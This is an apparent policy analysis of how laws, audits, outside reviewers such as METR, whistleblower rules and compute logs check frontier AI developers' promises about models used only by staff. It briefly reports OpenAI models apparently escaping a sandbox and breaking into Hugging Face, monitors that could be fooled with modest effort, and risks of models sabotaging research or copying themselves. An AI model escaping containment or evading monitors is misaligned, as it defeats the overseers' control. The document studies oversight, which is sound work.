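#### The Illinois audits

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check that it complies with the law's entire section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit also covers whatever the developer has promised there about internal use. For example, if a developer promises a safety review before staff use a model extensively, the auditor can ask for the review's records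 and check that it took place before that use began.

The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The auditor then reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

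The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer can also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The larger limitation is that the audit measures compliance rather than safety, so an auditor could find that a company had fully complied with a weak framework.

### EU law before a release

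The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used 10²⁵ operations, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). That is a tenth of the American threshold. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can comply. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that signing is voluntary, but that developers who follow the code are presumed to meet the Act's requirements.

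It is unclear whether these duties begin before a model goes on the market. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls coverage of internal deployment "an open question". The main argument for coverage distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a working tool built around a model. The Act applies when a company puts a system into service, including for its own use. It would therefore cover a coding assistant that a developer builds on an unreleased model and gives to its engineers, and Kwon and Casper think this also brings the underlying model under the Act. On Pistillo's analysis, a model not built into a working internal system stays outside the Act until release.

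Two exceptions weaken the argument. The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper consider the research exemption narrow, and an agent that also writes code for commercial products would seem to fall outside it. An agent that only runs experiments for the next model is a harder case, and this kind of internal use could speed up AI progress most. The Act also requires the company to have a link to the EU, such as a European office that uses the system. That link may be difficult to show if only engineers in California use the system.

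Even on the broadest reading, the EU would learn little about a model before release. Under the code, a developer writes its detailed Model Report when it places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper find that the main document covering internal systems is the developer's general safety framework, although developers must report serious incidents throughout a model's life. The code improves on the state laws in one respect, by listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

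### How a promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. The Attorney General can sue a developer that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer writes that a safety committee must approve any model before more than 100 employees use it. SB 53 requires neither the committee nor the 100-employee limit, but once the rule is in the framework, the developer breaks the law if it lets a 101st employee use an unapproved model.

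This is a clever way to regulate a fast-changing field because legislators do not have to decide which tests or safeguards are best, and companies can update their rules as they learn more. However, a fine of $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A lawsuit would probably harm mainly the company's reputation, and the Attorney General would first have to discover the violation. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems but can compel companies to provide it only through oversight.

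The developer can also change the rule, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Apparently, it could therefore relax a rule on staff use and rely on the new version for several weeks before publishing it.

The law also gives developers a reason to write less specific rules. The company with the 100-employee limit can break its promise by accident, which is hardly possible for a company that promises to assess internal risks "where appropriate". Both might satisfy California's requirement to describe their approach, but only the more precise company has taken on much legal risk. Vague wording was common before any law applied, so the law did not create the problem, but it gave developers another reason to avoid specific commitments.

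### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI responded to the new laws with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published on 28 May 2026, three months after the dispute over whether GPT-5.3-Codex complied with the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI names the new document as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond the law.

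The two documents describe several of the same dangers, but OpenAI promises less in the new one.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models used only by staff | Covers significant agents deployed only internally | Covers internal models "in some cases", for risks from getting around oversight |
| A model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking | High: security controls, and misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Tier 2: no specific safeguards |
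| A model that can attack many well-protected systems without human help | Critical: halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Tier 3: no specific safeguards |
| AI self-improvement | A separate category with its own thresholds | Part of "loss of control", with no threshold for the pace of research |

The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute centred on a clause about misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. The new document has no equivalent clause, so in a similar case now, OpenAI could answer that the clause is not part of its legal framework.

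The Attorney General could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53, since it seems to fit the law's definition of "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI also writes that the two documents "together describe" its practices, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who approves deployments. The law separately prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so OpenAI could not safely claim to follow the Preparedness Framework while ignoring it. But a lawsuit based on these arguments would be less certain to succeed than one over a clause in the document that OpenAI has named as its framework.

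Much of the new document's wording would be difficult to enforce. Risk assessment "may take place" throughout a model's life, and OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. A model may be approved for internal use "where applicable" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but OpenAI does not define how much risk is acceptable. The loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory", except for those on self-improvement.

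Some statements are firmer. OpenAI writes that it encrypts unreleased weights and runs models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections "by default". Even these statements describe measures rather than results. They can be true even if a model escapes its sandbox, so the Hugging Face breach did not necessarily violate the framework.

OpenAI's framework covers only some internal models, and this limit may also fall short of the law. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI appears to treat that one example as the whole requirement. An employee who used an unreleased model to help build a weapon would pose a risk from internal use even if the model did not evade oversight. The framework's security section describes staff screening and monitoring, which address part of this risk, but OpenAI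 does not promise to assess the risk before staff use a model.

There is a reasonable case for two documents. Companies would probably publish fewer ambitious safety goals if each one could lead to a lawsuit. With two documents, OpenAI can keep experimenting in the Preparedness Framework while meeting its legal duties elsewhere. The drawback is that its most important rules on internal models are again largely voluntary. One company's choice does not prove that the law caused the vaguer wording, since OpenAI also had to fit Californian and European requirements into a single text. That text will be harder to defend under New York's law from January 2027, because "in some cases" hardly seems to describe in detail how OpenAI handles the risks of internal use.

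## Checking compliance for models outsiders cannot see

A law can make a developer's promise binding, but someone still has to check whether the developer kept it. Outsiders can learn a good deal about a public model by using it. For example, they can test whether it refuses dangerous requests and compare its abilities with those in the system card. They can't do this with a model that only staff can use, and the company that made the promise holds nearly all the evidence about such a model.

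### Five facts to establish

Suppose a developer promises to monitor any model that could automate AI research, and to have the monitoring in place before its engineers use the model widely. To check this promise, someone would have to establish five facts:

| Fact | Evidence that would show it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The model exists | Records of training runs, and the list of models that staff can choose from | The developer; a cloud company may also see how heavily the developer uses its chips |
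| It is capable enough for the promise to apply | Test results, direct access to the model, and data on how it affects research | The developer, and any testers to whom it gives access |
| Staff use it widely, or let it work on its own | Usage logs showing the number of users and agents, their permissions, and how long agents run without a person's approval | The developer |
| The monitoring works | Records of alerts and responses, and tests in which someone tries to evade the monitors | The developer, and any testers it lets in |
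| The monitoring started before the wide use | The date of approval, compared with the dates in the usage logs | The developer |

Outsiders usually learn that an internal model exists from its developer, as with Anthropic's Model 2. Measuring the model's capability is difficult even with access. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. They tested public models for METR, and a developer's unreleased models may be stronger, so such results are at best a lower limit on what a company's models can do.

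A developer may also truthfully report that its monitors are on but not know how well they work. According to METR (2026), a METR researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic could disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort, though METR thought this would be very hard for the models of the time.

Sometimes the developer itself learns the facts late. Rep. Casar's office (2026) wrote to OpenAI that its models appeared to have broken into Hugging Face several days before the company knew. An auditor who had asked OpenAI during those days whether its tests were under control could have received an honest but wrong answer.

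### What outside reviewers saw

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk analyses at least five times since October 2025, with different access each time. In the table, the first entry comes from METR (2025) and the fourth from *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

| Review | What METR had to work with | Notable findings or limits |
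|---|---|---|
| October 2025, an early sabotage report | Redacted and unredacted drafts, plus further evidence in writing and in conversation | Redactions justified on balance |
| March 2026, sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report and other materials | Agreed with the conclusion; found several supporting claims weak |
| May 2026, automated research in the February risk report | Non-public materials, some of them from an earlier review | Agreed that the risk was very low; found the report's evidence inadequate |
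| October 2026, misalignment in the August risk report | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | "Relatively lightweight", in METR's own description |
| November 2026, automated research in the August risk report | The private report, extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Agreed that the risk was low; thought the threshold had plausibly been crossed |

The kind of access a reviewer has affects which mistakes they can find. METR had non-public materials when it found in May that Anthropic had miscounted a missing survey answer. A reviewer who sees only the finished report can criticise the reasoning, but is unlikely to catch an error in how the company summarised its own data.

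Anthropic's control over publication also varied. It could have vetoed the October 2026 review or redacted any part of it. It removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto is a problem, though, because readers see only the reviews that the company allowed. The November terms were better because, although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended heavily on the missing material.

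Anthropic used that right extensively in METR's separate assessment of how fast its research was accelerating. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a particular difficulty with automated research, because competitors may be able to speed up their own work using the best evidence of how AI speeds up one company's. That is a good reason to show such evidence only to a trusted reviewer. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain how to combine it, so more readers would have been especially useful. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what was withheld.

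Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Lorica points out that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR therefore depended on Anthropic for much of what it knew about the models it was assessing.

METR's exercise in early 2026 covered four companies, which makes it easier to tell whether one of them is unusually careless. METR says it had more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than in previous similar engagements. It wants regular outside assessments of the risks from internal use across the industry, and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. But the companies took part voluntarily, and none of these reviews was required before staff could start using a model.

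### When Anthropic must admit a reviewer

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP requires a full external review only if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with it.

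The redaction condition makes sense because a special reviewer is less necessary when everyone can read the evidence. It is also well safeguarded, since the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted, and employees who see the full version can object if the public version leaves out too much.

The capability condition is harder to defend. If Anthropic concludes that a model is just below the threshold, it can redact the evidence for that conclusion without having to let a reviewer check it. This was roughly the situation in August 2026, when Anthropic's private estimate was much closer to the threshold than its public statement suggested. METR discovered the discrepancy in a review that the rule did not require.

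Anthropic has since announced that it met the threshold, but it based this on models it expected to build. The rule applies to a report only if Anthropic concludes that a model covered in that report has crossed the threshold. A full review of the next report is therefore more likely than before, but not certain.

The Trust can close this gap. Since April 2026, it has been able to request a public or private review of all or part of any risk report, whatever the model's capability. It had not requested one for the August report, and the commentator thezvi thought it should at least request one for the next report.

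#### How a full review works

Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but the Trust must approve them. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review can have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people cannot have close personal ties to anyone there. Anthropic also wants reviewers whose income and reputation do not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them.

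The reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions. They assess its evidence and reasoning, state where they disagree, and judge whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. They cannot publish confidential information, but may otherwise criticise the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review.

These are better terms than METR had in October, but the review comes late. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust. The reviewers receive it within a week of the board, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, and several months after staff began using the model. Anthropic says it will try to schedule the reviewers' work before the board's review, and may later require this.

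#### Auditing the procedure

Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that a risk report came out on time and that at least 200 employees received the full version, but would not judge whether the risk was acceptable.

That limitation is less serious than it sounds, because several important questions about internal use are procedural. For example, a reviewer can compare dates to check whether a model was approved before it was first used. The larger problem is that Anthropic's policy sets few such deadlines for internal models and does not promise to publish the reviewer's findings. Illinois will require audits with public summaries from 2028.

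Researchers have proposed more thorough reviews. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) suggests minimal and more ambitious options for who reviews a company's compliance, what information they can use and how much they can publish. It lists security risks, cost and possible damage to the company's reputation among the drawbacks of such reviews. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels", ranging from an audit of limited duration to continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. METR's reviews seem closer to the lower end, since Anthropic largely decided what METR could see.

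### What staff can report

Employees can notice a broken commitment long before an annual reviewer does. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations of its policy anonymously. They can report to any of several recipients, including at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and can send complaints about that officer to a board member. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify the board, but it can choose whether to tell the public. In early 2026, Anthropic also added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

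Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. This is useful, but employees can report only what they know about. If the company confines a sensitive project to a small team, the people able to report a violation may be those who committed it.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer cannot punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so employees could report a broken promise about internal use as a violation. They are protected only when they report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or certain colleagues who can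 deal with the problem. The law does not list independent evaluators such as METR.

#### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely staff can talk to evaluators. The company had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on investigating the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the breach independently (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

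OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the breach. On 9 October, it added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It did not publish details of what they had done.

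The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and in posts on social media. Their accounts differ from person to person:

- **Korbak** said that OpenAI had told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while the work was under way, and Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood.
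- **Wang** said that OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.
- **Balesni** had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models possible to monitor. The letter says that he coordinated this with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

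All three denied leaking information about Astra to the press.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and both could be partly true. Someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing assigned work, especially if the rules are changing. A company worried about theft must also be able to dismiss people who mishandle its secrets.

But the effect on outside checks depends less on OpenAI's real reasons than on what the remaining staff think those reasons were. METR's assessment of Anthropic relied partly on interviews, which are useful only if people speak openly. An OpenAI employee who knows that METR's main contact lost his job, but not exactly why, has good reason to say less. Korbak and colleagues, who have a stake in the dispute, wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. No independent evidence, such as a staff survey, shows how widespread this fear was. The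 group's request that OpenAI set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations is sensible whichever account is true.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The three researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR, or to give outside auditors much narrower access. On 12 September, chief executive Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic made a similar pledge.

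OpenAI is continuing its work with METR. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, says that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce will assess OpenAI's safety work from inside the company. The arrangements include a secure workspace on site, a process for settling disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and rules on publication.

Apollo's part is the most relevant to internal deployment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. They will examine whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it occurs when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This is close to what Apollo had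 asked companies to check in 2025. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a narrower project, a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests by Transluce's team.

The fear of narrower access was better founded. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the four organisations' scopes were very narrow, that only two seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's Slack messages. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

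That last condition could deter the people an evaluator most needs to hear from, such as an engineer who knows that a team skipped a safety review, because they would have to tell the company about the conversation first. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot because nobody had forced OpenAI to run it, but said it did not fulfil Altman's pledge. That seems fair. OpenAI has reasons to restrict access to Slack, which must contain many trade secrets and private conversations. But it could let evaluators search for messages on a particular subject, or let any employee contact them in confidence. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers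 should be able to see how much the restrictions affected its findings.

#### Amodei's proposal

A company can end a voluntary programme whenever it wants. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading laboratories. Anthropic already argues in its policy that, in the long term, third parties should ideally decide which developers must justify the safety of their systems and whether those justifications are good enough.

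According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry is shaping regulation for its own benefit. The concern is reasonable in general, because large companies can afford requirements that would ruin a small competitor. It applies less to resident evaluators, because only the few companies with the most capable models would need them. Anthropic's policy also recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens.

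A more practical objection is that there may be too few evaluators. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about two and a half full-time staff and addressed one main question. The same effort all year at four companies would take about ten people for that question alone. METR also has roles at Anthropic and OpenAI, so a flaw in its methods could mislead the public about both companies.

Evaluators inside a company are also a security risk, since each is another person who could leak or steal something. A law could require background checks and secure workspaces, but it would be hard to give evaluators enough access to find a hidden problem without also exposing valuable secrets.

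### Logs and computing records

Records can settle some questions without relying on people to remember what happened or be brave enough to report it. A usage log can show when staff first used a model, how many agents they ran and what permissions those agents had. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work, and OpenAI says it monitors all internal use involving tools, so much of this information should already exist.

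An outsider also needs to know that nobody has altered the log. A developer could give an auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the contents. The auditor would need to see the log only if a dispute arose, and could then check that it still matched the code. This method detects later changes, but not activity that nobody logged.

Computing records are a partial check for unreported activity, because the chip time a developer spends on training, experiments, customers and staff should add up to the total available. Even a gap of about a tenth could hide a large internal deployment. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month (100,000 × 24 × 30). If its records account for 65 million, the remaining 7 million may just be repairs and idle time. But if one copy of a model needs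 eight chips, 7 million chip-hours would also be enough to run about 1,200 copies continuously for the month (7,000,000 ÷ (8 × 720)).

The total also does not show what the chips were doing. Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep enough information for an inspector to confirm which training run had produced them. Inspectors would also track chip sales to prevent anyone from building a hidden cluster. This could help show that an undeclared model exists, but it would be less useful for finding out what staff do with a model after training, since the same weights could be used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model.

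### One promise worked through

Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days shows where checking fails. The 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed publicly. If engineers start using such a model on 1 March, and Anthropic makes this determination on 1 June and publishes the analysis on 25 June, the company meets the deadline.

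In March, only Anthropic's staff and any evaluators it has told would know that the model exists. A cloud company might see heavier use of its chips but could not easily tell a new model from more work for an old one.

An outside tester could compare the model's capabilities with those of earlier models if Anthropic provided access. Without access, outsiders would have to rely on the company's own tests.

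Logs would show how many people used the model and for what. But the policy does not specify how much use makes a model "internally deployed", so Anthropic could argue that a small group of engineers was still testing it.

The developer promised to publish an analysis but did not commit to a particular safeguard. Anyone can confirm that the analysis was published, but only someone inside the company could test whether the monitoring it describes works.

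The annual reviewer could compare 1 June with 25 June and correctly find that Anthropic had met its deadline, even though staff had been using the model for almost four months.

The check works only if Anthropic makes the determination. If Anthropic had never made it, the 30 days would not have started, and the reviewer would have found no missed deadline. To object, the reviewer would have to argue that Anthropic should have recognised the risk sooner, which is a judgement about substance that the procedural review leaves out. An employee could make the same argument through the reporting channel, but showing that colleagues had judged the risk badly is much harder than showing that they had missed a date.

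Anthropic could fix this by starting the 30 days at an event that appears in its logs, such as the first day that more than 50 employees use a new model, or the first day that the model does research overnight without supervision. If either happened on 1 March, the analysis would be due by 31 March. The company would have to write about some models that turned out to pose little extra risk, but a page or two might be enough for those.

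Under OpenAI's newer practice, a model must pass a safety review before it leaves its isolated research environment for ordinary staff use. An evaluator who received the date of each review and the model's first log entry from outside that environment could check in a few minutes whether the review came first.

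## How far the revisions answered the criticism

By December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published rules on models that only their staff use, which was what the critics of 2025 had wanted most. The critics made nine demands, which gives 27 cases across the three companies. The published rules meet the demand fully in one case, partly in 19 and not at all in seven.

### The demands compared

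The table covers Anthropic's RSP 3.4, Google DeepMind's FSF 3.1, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) and Frontier Governance Framework (FGF). It leaves out practices that a company has described only elsewhere, because the company can drop those without amending its framework.

| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test before wide internal use | Partly: must keep to the practices in its risk reports, including a review before internal deployment, or report a change | Partly: PF requires tests of significant internal-only agents before deployment | Partly: safety case before high-risk use of a model at a research level, but full risk assessment only before external release |
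| 2. Protect the weights early | Partly: keeps ASL-3 protections; defence against states is a recommendation | Partly: PF requires High security during development and a halt at Critical | Partly: recommends RAND levels but can depart from them |
| 3. Limit and monitor staff access | Partly: keeps ASL-3 protections; full logging is only a goal | Partly: FGF describes staff screening and monitoring | No: misuse measures are a condition of external deployment only |
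| 4. Monitor and audit the models | Partly: risk reports must describe monitoring once serious sabotage is plausible | Partly: PF requires misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use at High cybersecurity | Partly: periodic misalignment assessment at the stealth level |
| 5. Make someone responsible | Partly: Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" decisions | Partly: Safety Advisory Group advises and leaders decide | Partly: a company body must approve high-risk internal use at certain levels |
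| 6. Tell a government | Partly: publishes reports on its riskiest unreleased models | No | Partly: "aims" to report an unmitigated, material risk |
| 7. Publish policies and protect staff who report violations | Fully: rules for risk reports, anonymous reporting, no non-disparagement agreements on safety | Partly: FGF covers internal models "in some cases" | Partly: publishes its approval rule but not who approves |
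| 8. Admit outside reviewers | Partly: compulsory for some redacted reports | No: FGF says it "may solicit" advice | No: consults experts "as needed" |
| 9. Share access | No | No | No |

#### Review before use

Google DeepMind has the strongest written rule on the first and fifth demands, because it requires approval before certain high-risk uses. Anthropic must publish more about its internal models than the other two, but it can do so after it has started using them.

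OpenAI would do best on these two demands if practices counted as well as firm commitments. Since November 2026, it has described a safety review that every model must pass before staff use it for ordinary work. The review would fully meet the first demand, and probably the fifth. OpenAI could make the review a firm commitment by including it in the new framework it has promised.

#### Staff access

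Google DeepMind leaves misuse by employees to ordinary company controls. Anthropic has firmer protections against its models helping with biological and chemical weapons. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that Anthropic's policy only recommends some of the strictest controls, and does so for the whole industry. These include dividing up internal access and enforcing usage rules against everyone up to the chief executive. Forethought's researchers had asked for security that could stop senior executives, which Anthropic agrees with in principle but has not promised.

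#### Reports to governments

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has no written policy of notifying authorities when tests show that a model is too dangerous to deploy. Google DeepMind cited its clause on unmitigated risks. This difference matters less than it did in 2025, because California now requires large developers to send the state summaries of their internal risk assessments, regardless of their frameworks.

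#### Reviewers and whistleblowers

Only Anthropic has written down when it must admit an outside reviewer. In an OpenAI pilot, four organisations are assessing the company's safety work from the inside. This may well reveal more than a review of a finished report, but OpenAI could end the pilot without breaking its framework.

The rating of "fully" for Anthropic on the seventh demand is slightly generous, because the company does not specify which internal decisions count as "relevant". The Future of Life Institute found that only two of nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published a whistleblower policy.

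#### Shared access

Only Forethought asked companies to give independent parties access to their most powerful models, and no company promises to do so. Anthropic did give cybersecurity partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, but it chose the partners and could have kept the model to itself.

### Independent ratings

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. It surveys companies, and a panel of outside experts grades each one on its answers and on public evidence. The institute is not a neutral judge, because one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The survey answers are still useful, because few other organizations ask several companies the same questions about internal use.

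One survey question is whether outside safety tests came before or after "broad" internal deployment, defined as many teams having access for normal use. This definition is clearer than the phrase "widespread internal usage" in METR's 2025 demand. The answers below come from the July and December 2025 editions of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
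|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After (o3) | After (GPT-5) |
| xAI | No outside tests (Grok 3) | Before (Grok 4) |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | Partly before (GLM-4 Plus) | Partly before (GLM-4.6) |
| Anthropic | No survey response | No answer to this question |
| Google DeepMind | No survey response | No answer to this question |

"Partly before" means outside tests of hacking, scheming and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances) came before broad use. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey in late 2025.

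OpenAI's answers look bad, but it was the only one of the three leading companies to give any. METR's first demand was for developers to test their models before wide internal use, and it did not require outsiders to do the testing. OpenAI may have run its own tests first, so its answers do not prove that it ignored this demand. They are better evidence on the eighth demand, because they show that thousands of employees could have been using a model before any outsider had finished checking it.

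The other companies' answers to the Future of Life Institute are weaker evidence than they appear, and the institute cannot verify them. xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 came first, but it also said that it had no formal risk management requirements for internal deployment, so it was not obliged to do the same for its next model. Zhipu answered that some outside tests were already complete, which seems inconsistent with its statement in July that it "intend[ed]" to share its model with outside evaluators.

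#### The 2026 edition

OpenAI gave the same answer about GPT-5.5 in 2026. The Future of Life Institute recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use rather than after. The institute calls OpenAI the only company to disclose when it does these evaluations, although the appendix to the institute's report also lists "before" for another company. The review before staff use that OpenAI described in November largely follows the recommendation, but it is internal, so outside tests could still come later.

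The Future of Life Institute listed Google DeepMind's new coverage of internal deployment as progress, but found it unclear which body could stop a deployment independently of the company's executives. It recommended that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It also urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their earlier commitments to pause. Google DeepMind had written in version 1.0 that it "would" put deployment or development on hold if a model advanced faster than its safeguards, but it has made no such commitment since version 3.0. Pausing was not one of the nine demands, but a rule on internal use is less effective if the company does not have to stop when it fails to comply.

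Monitoring shows the clearest improvement. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public plan at Anthropic or OpenAI for monitoring and controlling misaligned models inside the company, and only an early sketch at Google DeepMind. By June 2026, it had found a public plan at OpenAI, which was using one of its strongest reasoning models to review what its internal coding agents did. The institute also cited Anthropic's logging plans and Google DeepMind's clause on the stealth level.

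The grades are harder to interpret because no grade covers internal deployment alone. Monitoring of internal models is one of four indicators under "existential safety".

| Company | Existential safety, December 2025 | Existential safety, July 2026 | Safety frameworks, December 2025 | Safety frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D | D+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D | D+ | C+ | C+ |
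| Google DeepMind | D | D | C+ | C |

Google DeepMind's framework grade fell even though the company had strengthened its rules on internal use, so these grades are a poor measure of progress on the nine demands. They also leave out later changes, because the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Anthropic narrowed its reporting rules in July, and OpenAI introduced most of its new controls after that.

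#### The companies' replies

OpenAI's replies changed between editions. When asked in 2025 what safety testing it required before broad internal use, OpenAI cited its rule for models at the Critical level and said it had none, according to the Future of Life Institute. In 2026, it replied that once models reach High cybersecurity capability, internal deployment "itself becomes a meaningful surface to consider". It gave the example of a model that also had long-range autonomy and might copy itself elsewhere or sabotage research. OpenAI had therefore accepted something close to the critics' argument before the Hugging Face breach.

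The other two companies revealed less. When asked which safeguards it required for broad internal use, Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that it had a "nuanced rigorous approach" that depended on the product, the type of harm and the use, but did not say which safeguards were compulsory. Google DeepMind said it had implemented everything that version 3.1 required for the risks it had detected.

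Stein-Perlman approved of OpenAI's decision to cover agents used only internally, which is the closest any early critic came to saying that a revision had met a concern. Like the GovAI reviewer of Google DeepMind's version 3.1, Stein-Perlman welcomed a broader scope but wanted clearer consequences. Both responses are consistent with the many "partly" entries in the comparison above.

### What caused the revisions

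Critics probably influenced what the companies wrote about internal use, but more capable models, incidents and laws had more effect on when they wrote it. The order of events rules out some other explanations but cannot prove this one.

| Period | Criticism, incident or law | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to October 2024 | Stein-Perlman questions DeepMind's wording (May 2024) | Anthropic covers misuse by staff (September 2023) and adds a threshold for automated research (October 2024); OpenAI limits development (December 2023) |
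| January to February 2025 | METR's note on unreleased models (17 January) | Google DeepMind adds a section on deceptive alignment but no approval for staff use (4 February) |
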